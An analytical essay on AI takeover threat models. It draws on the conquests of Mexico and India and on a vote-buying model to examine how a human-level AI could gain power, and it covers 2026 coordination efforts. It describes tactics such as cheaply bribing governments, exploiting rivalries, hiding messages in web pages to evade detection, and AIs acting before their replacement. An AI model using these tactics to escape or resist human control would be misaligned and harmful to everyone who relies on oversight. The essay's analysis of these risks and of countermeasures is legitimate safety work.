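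In 1765, after the East India Company had won another war, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company promised him a yearly payment but stopped paying within a decade. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century, the Company had an army of nearly 200,000, most of them Indians, and fewer than 1,000 senior British civil servants in India. An ordinary Indian infantryman in Bengal, known as a sepoy, earned a modest wage of about seven rupees a month. But the Company usually paid on time and gave pensions, while many Indian rulers owed their soldiers months of back pay.

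The Company also got rival rulers to pay for its troops. Under a subsidiary alliance, a prince gave up his independent foreign policy and paid for a Company force to protect him from his neighbours, though he had no protection from the Company itself. The Marathas, a confederacy in western and central India, helped the Company defeat the kingdom of Mysore in 1792, and by 1818 the Company had defeated them too. Hyderabad signed an alliance in 1798 and survived as a princely state until 1948.

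William Dalrymple argues in *The Anarchy*, his 2019 history of the East India Company, that by around 1800 the Company's advantage over Indian rivals came mainly from credit and no longer from better weapons. Indian bankers lent to it because it had a steady tax income and a record of repaying them. This gives some support to the idea that an AI could gain power without great charm, since lenders mostly care about being repaid. But the Company had owned property and signed contracts in its own name for two centuries, and an AI that nobody can sue would find it much harder to borrow.

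### When the soldiers changed sides

The East India Company kept most of its sepoys, or Indian soldiers, in service for a century by paying them reliably. But on 10 May 1857, sepoys at Meerut killed their British officers, marched to Delhi and declared their allegiance to the Mughal emperor. They had heard that new rifle cartridges, which soldiers had to bite open, were greased with cow and pig fat, and this offended both Hindus and Muslims. Their other grievances included lost allowances and the Company's 1856 takeover of Awadh, the kingdom many of them came from.

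At the time, the Company had well over 200,000 Indian soldiers and about 40,000 European ones. Most of the regular infantry regiments in its Bengal army mutinied, or their officers disarmed them first. The men came from the same districts, shared the same complaints and watched one another. If each regiment had decided independently, so many would hardly have turned in the same few months. People who work for a hated employer, like potential informers, may stay quiet for years and then all turn on it together.

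The East India Company nearly lost control of northern India in the 1857 mutiny, but most of its other recruits stayed loyal. The Madras army, recruited in the south, took almost no part in the mutiny, and Sikh and Gurkha soldiers helped to recapture Delhi that September. Britain also sent reinforcements. An AI could get similar protection by recruiting people who have little in common, but it has no home country to send an army.

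The rebels lost, but Parliament still transferred the Company's territories to the Crown in 1858. The Company had itself been an agent that its principal struggled to supervise, because letters between London and Calcutta took months and men like Clive made their own fortunes in the meantime.

### What did the work

Neither case has a single cause, but existing quarrels mattered a great deal in both, and the newcomers didn't have to create them.

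| Factor | Mexico, 1519–1521 | East India Company, 1757–1857 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing feuds | Essential, since they supplied nearly the whole army | Essential at first, when the nawab's own court turned on him |
| Technology | Large on open ground and on the lake | Useful, but rivals bought similar guns and hired European officers |
| Money | Promises of gold and land won over the Spaniards sent to arrest Cortés | Probably the main cause after 1765 |
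| Disease | Important in the siege, too late to explain the alliances | No decisive part |
| Social skill | Real, but human, and partly Malintzin's | Real, but human, with a good deal of plain fraud |
| Luck | A landing among discontented subjects | A rainstorm at Plassey that soaked the nawab's gunpowder |

The table supports the claim that superhuman social skill is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that ordinary skill is enough by itself. Cortés also had horses and steel, and the Company had money and trained regiments, so an AI that could offer only conversation would have fewer resources than either.

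### The expeditions that failed

People remember Cortés because he won, but other Spanish expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 people to attempt his own conquest. Only four of those who marched inland eventually reached Mexico City. Starting in 1539, Hernando de Soto led more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States. He conquered nothing, and he and about half of his men died. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, led hundreds of Spaniards and thousands of Native people over the Andes in 1534, lost many of them to the cold, and sold his ships and equipment to Pizarro's partner.

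When someone at Kokotajlo's talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had found little and starved. He had argued in the essay that his cases weren't cherry-picked, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. Counting by empire is a reasonable way to judge whether small forces can beat big empires, but it is less useful for estimating how often ambitious newcomers succeed. Even Afonso did worse than the essay says. His plan needed control of the entrance to the Red Sea, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

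The Company's history has the same bias. In the 1680s it went to war with the Mughal empire while the empire was still strong, lost, and had to beg for a pardon and pay a fine. The French East India Company trained Indian soldiers and backed rival claimants to Indian thrones before the British copied the method on a large scale. The French company still lost nearly everything it had in India. The same approach could fail or succeed depending on how united the opponents were and who else was competing.

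Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten expeditions each had a 1 in 5 chance of a great conquest. The chance that at least two would succeed is about 62 per cent. Later generations would then know of at least two astonishing conquests, although any particular expedition would probably have failed. The historical record is therefore compatible with fairly poor odds for each attempt.

Selection bias does little to weaken Kokotajlo's conclusion that such conquests are "occasionally possible", because a single real example is enough to support it. The bias does matter for estimating how likely an AI would be to succeed, and success rates for modern coups are a separate question. The consequences of failure also matter. When Narváez's men died in Florida, people in Spain could still send another expedition, and the people of Florida couldn't stop them from trying. An AI that failed once might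 lose access to its computers, and its developers would know what to look for the next time.

### Where an AI would differ

Aztec warriors had to kill Cortés to stop him, but an AI's opponents may own the hardware it runs on and be able to switch it off remotely. The AI would then depend on its opponents, as a conquistador would if Moctezuma owned his food, ships and horses. Cortés was in roughly that position during his first months in Tenochtitlan, which is why Townsend doubts that he was giving the orders.

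The conquerors also benefited from surprise. Nobody in Mexico had seen a horse, and the Incas let Pizarro approach their emperor because they did not expect 168 men to kidnap him. Modern governments exchange news within minutes, and their officials have read stories about treacherous machines all their lives, so they would be harder to surprise. But a government that understood the danger could still make a deal with an AI to get ahead of a rival.

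Other differences favour the AI. Cortés had one chain of interpreters and could visit one city at a time, whereas a thousand copies of an AI could talk to every faction in a country on the same day. A human-level AI would already know the history of these conquests and a lot about the people it was dealing with, while Cortés started out with rumours of a rich empire. The Company's officials in India often waited a year or more for a reply from London, but copies of an AI could consult one another in seconds. Even if the copies disagreed, they might still succeed. Kokotajlo was struck that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all won while fighting or quarrelling with their own countrymen.

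An AI also risks little by asking people for help and being turned down. Cortés had to risk his life to find out whether the Tlaxcalans would join him, while a copy of an AI risks only a failed conversation, unless the person it approaches tells someone who can trace it.

Kokotajlo imagines that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of people, rather than humans against robots. One group would have AI advisers, who by the end would somehow have become its real rulers. The group would guard the AI's servers in order to win its own war, which would solve the AI's hardware problem for a while. But these allies could also switch the AI off, which would give them more power over it than the Tlaxcalans ever had over Cortés. Whether they did so in time would depend on whether they noticed that they were no longer in charge and whether they could still do without the AI.

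## Whether people would hold together against an AI

To stop an AI from gaining power, people would have to notice what it was doing and then act. Those best placed to act might prefer to leave it to others or to make their own deals with the AI. Humanity does not make decisions as a single player, although stories about AI takeover often treat it as one. The Aztecs' neighbours did not unite against Cortés, nor did India's rulers against the East India Company.

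Defection means leaving a coalition against an AI, or refusing to join one, because the defector gains more by siding with the AI or staying out. A defector doesn't have to like the AI or trust it much.

### Leaving it to the others

A country that resisted an AI might have to switch off data centres that its economy relied on, give up a military advantage or risk retaliation. It would be safe without doing any of this if enough other countries resisted, and its sacrifices would achieve nothing if too few did. Economists call this a collective action problem.

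Suppose ten countries face an AI and can stop it only if at least seven of them act. Acting costs a country 2, and a takeover would cost it 100. A country's own decision matters only if exactly six of the other nine act. In that case the country is pivotal, meaning that its single choice decides the outcome for everyone. Acting is worth the cost if

chance of being pivotal × 100 > 2

so a chance of just over 2 per cent is enough. Whether a country has that chance depends on what it expects of the others. The table assumes that they decide independently.

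| Chance that each other country acts | Chance that exactly six of the nine act | Is acting worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | No |
| 50% | 16% | Yes |
| 95% | 0.8% | No |

A country therefore joins if it is unsure whether the others will succeed, and stays out if it is fairly sure either way.

The numbers are invented, and governments also care about their reputations and their allies. But the example suggests that governments are better placed than private citizens to resist an AI. Only a few countries control much of the world's AI hardware, so each has a real chance of deciding the outcome. One protester among millions has almost no chance of doing so, and needs some other reason to protest, such as anger or a sense of duty.

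### How to buy a vote for almost nothing

An AI could make the problem worse by rewarding people who stood aside. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that an outsider can sometimes get a committee to approve a proposal that every member opposes while paying almost nothing.

In a simple example, five voters decide on a proposal by majority in an open vote, and each will lose 10 if it passes. A briber promises 11 to anyone whose yes vote was needed for the proposal to pass, and 0.1 to anyone else who votes yes. The table shows one voter's result in every situation.

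| How many of the other four vote yes | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the proposal fails either way) | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 (this vote decides) | 0 | 1, which is 11 − 10 |
| 3 or 4 (the proposal passes either way) | −10 | −9.9 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so a voter who cares only about these payments and losses doesn't have to guess what the others will do. All five vote yes. Any one of them could have voted no without changing the result, so nobody is pivotal. The briber pays each voter 0.1, or 0.5 in total, and the voters lose 50 between them.

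The bribe works because the promise of 11, which the briber never has to pay, removes the only situation in which a member would have been better off voting no. Bribing a single decision-maker would take slightly more than 10, about 20 times as much. This is surprising, because one usual reason for giving a decision to a committee is that committees should be harder to corrupt.

In Dal Bó's 2004 draft of *Bribing Voters*, the voters are three neighbours who own a green space, and the briber is a developer who wants to buy it cheaply and build houses on it. The result holds for groups of any size and for any majority rule short of unanimity. The briber doesn't need to approach everybody. With five voters, she can ignore one, because if the other four vote yes, no single voter can change the outcome.

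It is unclear how often anything like this happens. Dal Bó suggests it might explain why interest groups in American politics seem to receive benefits worth far more than they spend on influence, by one estimate about 10,000 times more. But there are other possible explanations, and he gives no example of a briber who made an offer in exactly this form.

### What raises the price

The scheme works only if the briber can see how each person voted, the voters believe she will pay, and they have no way of binding one another to vote no. Talking alone doesn't help them, because even if all five promised one another to vote no, each would still do better by breaking the promise.

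The price rises steeply when one of the conditions fails. These are the approximate prices for the same five voters, using Dal Bó's formulas.

| Arrangement | What the briber must spend |
|---|---|
| Open vote by majority | 0.5 |
| Open vote, but each yes-voter also suffers a personal loss of 1 | just over 5 |
| Secret vote by majority | just over 30 |
| Vote that must be unanimous | just over 50 |
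| Open vote, but each yes-voter also suffers a personal loss of 20 | just over 90 |

With a secret ballot, the briber can't tell whose vote was decisive. She can still promise to pay people if the proposal passes, but then she has to compensate a majority of the voters in full. Under a unanimity rule, every yes vote is decisive, so she has to compensate everyone.

The personal loss could be a guilty conscience, public disgrace or a prison sentence, but the voter must suffer it for voting yes even if the proposal would have passed anyway. A law against helping an AI take power would work this way, since a helper who thought the takeover was inevitable would still have a reason to refuse. An enforceable pact among the voters can have the same effect if anyone who votes yes has to pay the others a large fine. Dal Bó suggests that political parties do something similar for legislators by making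 their deals with one another credible.

Counter-offers also help, because the original briber can no longer rely on a few small payments if somebody else is willing to pay members to vote no. But Dal Bó adds that the cheap scheme can survive if it costs rivals even a little to enter the bidding. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a later model of the same problem, assumes that bribed members coordinate on the outcome they like best. The briber then has to pay substantial bribes, but she still benefits from bribing more than a bare majority, because this makes each member less likely to cast the deciding vote.

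Suppose, finally, that the voters trust the briber to pay 0.1 but not 11. A voter who votes yes now gains 0.1 but loses 10 if that vote decides the result, so voting yes is worthwhile only when the chance of deciding it is below 1 per cent. Voters who expect a close result will refuse. Those who think the others have already given in will take the money, and they may be right that refusing would achieve nothing.

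### When the voters are governments

Governments and companies could face a choice similar to voting on whether an AI may take over, though nobody will hold an actual vote. Voting yes would mean giving the AI servers, workers or protection, or just not interfering with it. The AI could easily see who had voted yes, because it would be running on the servers they supplied.

How many governments an AI would need to win over would depend on technology and geography. If one host country could keep the AI safe, one government's agreement would be enough, and every government would have reason to fear that another would accept. If any of several powers could reach the AI's hardware and destroy it, the AI would need all of them to hold back, which would be much harder to achieve. It is therefore safer for several countries to have the means of shutting an AI down than for only one to have them,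 provided that each could act without waiting for the rest.

Shulman's account of AIs bargaining with states that have fallen behind faces this problem. Patel doubted that any government would knowingly help an AI raise a robot army. He could more easily imagine an AI posing as a human group, such as a Japanese crime syndicate that wanted a server farm and couldn't rent one. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could point out that it had never voted for the officials it was supposed to obey, or say that it had nothing against people and had the means to treat its helpers well. And if one government refused, another might accept.

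That last argument is the strongest, because a government can accept it without trusting the AI's promises about the distant future. It only has to believe that somebody else will take the deal. It would then rather have the technology that comes with the deal, just as a voter who expects to lose takes the 0.1. The big reward for a pivotal helper, by contrast, would come only after the AI had won, and the AI would find it hard to make that promise credible because it would no longer need its helpers. So bribery works best on governments that are already pessimistic about one another.

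Patel also asked whether governments might rather see most of their people die than lose all power to an AI. Shulman thought leaders facing certain, immediate destruction might prefer to accept the AI's demands, keep trying to catch up, and hope it would keep its promises. He was imagining an AI with weapons that could kill most of humanity, which goes well beyond the human-level case. But the argument that others will give in anyway doesn't depend on such weapons.

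Patel's doubt seems more justified for some governments than for others. The United States and China could each expect its choice to be pivotal, since an AI would find it hard to take over while either was determined to stop it. Their leaders would also give up their own power by helping an AI take over. A small, isolated government that expected the great powers to dominate it anyway would have less to lose. But it would probably also have less to offer an AI, because stronger countries could attack any site it provided.

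Such an attack isn't certain, though. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky suggests AIs might make a deal with a government to defend a piece of territory. With enough weapons and human allies there, they could make others reluctant to attack, as many fairly small countries do today. The host's neighbours would then have a collective action problem of their own, because each would want another army to go in first.

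### A danger that people dispute

In the cases discussed so far, the countries all agree that the AI is dangerous, but in practice they might not. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he thinks that even if AIs at a secure site were plainly gathering resources and behaving unethically, "the full scale and nature of the threat could easily remain ambiguous".

Doubt about the danger makes people less likely to join a common front. In the example with ten countries, a government that thinks each of the others has an even chance of acting has a 16 per cent chance of being pivotal. If it is certain of the danger, acting is worth about 16 to it and costs 2. If it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the AI means any harm, acting is worth about 1.6, so it stays out. Even a government that is certain might stay out if it thinks the others are doubtful, because its own effort would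 probably be wasted if each of them had only a 20 per cent chance of acting (the top row of the table).

Governments will also choose between experts. Shulman told Patel that an official who cared only about staying ahead of foreign rivals would have reason to promote a scientist such as LeCun, who dismisses the danger, while a more worried official might promote Hinton. He still thought the situation was much better than if the whole field had assured governments that everything was under control, and he hoped research would narrow the disagreement before the decision became urgent.

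Evidence wouldn't settle every disagreement. People who think AI should succeed humanity might agree that an AI was gaining power and be pleased about it. Others would have ordinary reasons for disbelief. They might distrust a warning about one company's AI because its competitors would welcome such a warning. An official who had relied on that AI for years would have to admit a serious mistake to accept the warning.

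### Companies in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that describes a collective action problem in their own industry. They warned that AI research might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down at once.

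One of them was John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines (not the Carl Shulman whom Patel interviewed). He wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Such knowledge could move a government or company out of the top row of the table, because each would have less reason to think the others were unconcerned.

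The heads of the companies went further in September. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on a Saturday (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). But they agreed only on a principle. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops to monitor safety from inside. He immediately committed Anthropic to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Resident evaluators would matter more than another statement, because they could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their word.

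ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, resisted the idea of a coordinated slowdown. Companies that agreed to slow down would lose customers and staff to a large company that didn't. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

A company that refused to slow down AI development might still fight an AI that attacked it. Slowing down would mean giving up money now because of a danger that many people doubt, so companies' difficulty in agreeing to it is only weak evidence of how they would respond to an open bid for power. It is better evidence of how they would act before then, when an AI would be easiest to stop but the reasons for stopping it would be least obvious.

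### Governments in 2026

Rivalry between the United States and China gives an AI its most obvious opportunity to play people off against each other. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who thought American supporters and opponents of a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. If each country interprets the other's caution as a trick, an AI would have to do very little to divide them.

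Amodei's plan includes agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought the easiest to reach would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AIs that improve themselves would be harder still. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. If he is right that countries would give up little, that would help a great deal. In the ten-country example, cutting the cost of acting from 2 to 0.5 would bring in even the country that had stayed out because it was confident the others would succeed.

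After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press. A government that discovered an AI was making it offers could use the channel to warn the other. A warning alone wouldn't be enough, since Dal Bó's scheme works whether or not the voters know about one another's bribes, but it would give the governments a chance to arrange penalties or counter-offers.

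Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had nevertheless agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). In the same week, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

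If both countries kept this promise, it would be harder for an AI, or for a human leader with obedient AIs, to seize power with automated weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Until each can check what the other is doing, the pledge resembles the promises that Dal Bó's voters make to one another before they vote. It still has some value as common knowledge, because each leader now knows that the other is willing to say publicly that people should stay in charge.

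### An argument about handing over

The clearest disagreement of 2026 was about whether people should ever willingly give up some control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

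Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him saying AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning.

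The people in this argument disagreed about which decisions people could safely delegate to an AI. None of them defended a takeover, which by definition most people would oppose, but this kind of disagreement could still make it harder for people to unite against an AI. Suppose an AI already ran a country's hospitals and power grid, and asked for more freedom to prevent accidents. Some people would consider this a sensible extension of what it already did, while others would see the start of a takeover. The AI could gain a good deal of power while they argued about which it was.

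Competition can also change the limits people set on AI. According to Mills, Amodei said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. A government that held this view could want people to stay in charge and still hand military decisions to AIs because it didn't trust another government to refrain.

The American public seems more united than the executives. The pollster AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that most US adults think AI is developing too fast. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". If many voters feel this way, a politician who made a deal with an AI would face a heavy personal penalty whether or not the deal changed anything. Penalties of this kind make Dal Bó's voters expensive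 to bribe.

Concern hasn't yet produced a law. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. A poll can measure whether people want slower progress, but not what they would give up for it. That becomes clearer only when they have to choose between slower AI and something else they want, such as cheaper services or a lead over China.

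### Rivals who did unite

Rivals have sometimes overcome these problems, as Napoleon's enemies eventually did after earlier failures. In 1805 Prussia stayed out of the war while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, and afterwards it accepted the territory of Hanover from him. The following year it learned that he had offered Hanover back to Britain. Prussia then went to war at a much worse moment, and he destroyed most of its army within weeks.

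By March 1814 Napoleon's enemies had learned to make defection harder. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a treaty at Chaumont in which each promised not to make a separate peace. Each also agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field, a contribution the others could see, and Britain paid the other three a subsidy of £5 million to counter anything Napoleon might offer them. He abdicated the next month. But it had taken the allies more than 20 years and several failed coalitions to reach this agreement. Countries facing an AI that could copy itself in minutes might not have time for a second attempt.

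Joseph Stalin's 1939 deal with Adolf Hitler is closer to the bargain that Patel thought no government would be stupid enough to accept. Stalin received part of Poland and freedom to act in the Baltic states, and he supplied Germany with grain and oil until it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Britain and the Soviet Union, which had distrusted each other for two decades, became allies within weeks. The attack had removed any doubt about the danger and ended Stalin's hope of a better deal. A politically competent AI would try not to give its opponents such a clear signal.

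Rivals have also cooperated in peacetime. The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide in 1958 and donated huge quantities of vaccine, and an American led the campaign that ended the disease in 1977. Each country benefited from vaccinating its own people, and the virus, unlike an AI, could not offer either government a deal. Even while cooperating, the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

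The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with defection more directly. It made staying out costly by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and it later gave poorer countries money to help them comply. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be affordable, while a country that gave up advanced AI could lose a large part of its future income and military strength.

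People would probably need similar arrangements to hold together against an AI, including penalties for helping it and rewards for reporting its offers. Governments would have to agree on these in advance, because a government that had already accepted an AI's help would have a strong reason to block them.

### Whether the AIs would hold together

AIs could have the same difficulties. Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes that they will cooperate with each other. If they don't, each AI that wants power has to worry about the other AIs as well as about us.

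Shulman told Patel that AIs might fall out with each other over when to act. Waiting would let people build more robots and factories for the AIs to capture later. But if an AI waited, its developer might replace it with a newer model, whose aims could be different. The older AI might therefore prefer a risky early attempt, even if this ruined the chances of the AIs that would have gained by waiting.

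He also compared rival AI factions to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that attacks a neighbour may die in the fight, and if it wins, it has removed only one of many competitors. The lions that stay out of the fight do best. Similarly, any one AI has less reason to risk attacking humanity if the others would share the benefits.

Copies of one model may be much better at holding together than people. A soldier can desert and hope that the rest of the army stays, but a copy that deserted would have to expect the other copies to desert too, so it couldn't benefit from their efforts while making none itself. This doesn't apply to models that different companies have trained to behave differently. Such models would need to find one another, communicate without people noticing and agree on how to divide what they won. Shulman thinks the communication would be fairly easy, since an AI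 could hide messages in ordinary web pages or scientific papers. Agreeing on the division could be harder, because the models would have the same trouble making believable promises to one another as to people.

If any one AI could expose a secret plan, the plan also needs something like unanimous support, so people might need to win over only one of the AIs to stop it. But divisions among AIs would not necessarily make us safe. Two groups of AIs struggling for power might each seek human allies to guard their own servers and attack the other group's, and people who had failed to unite against one AI could end up fighting on both sides.
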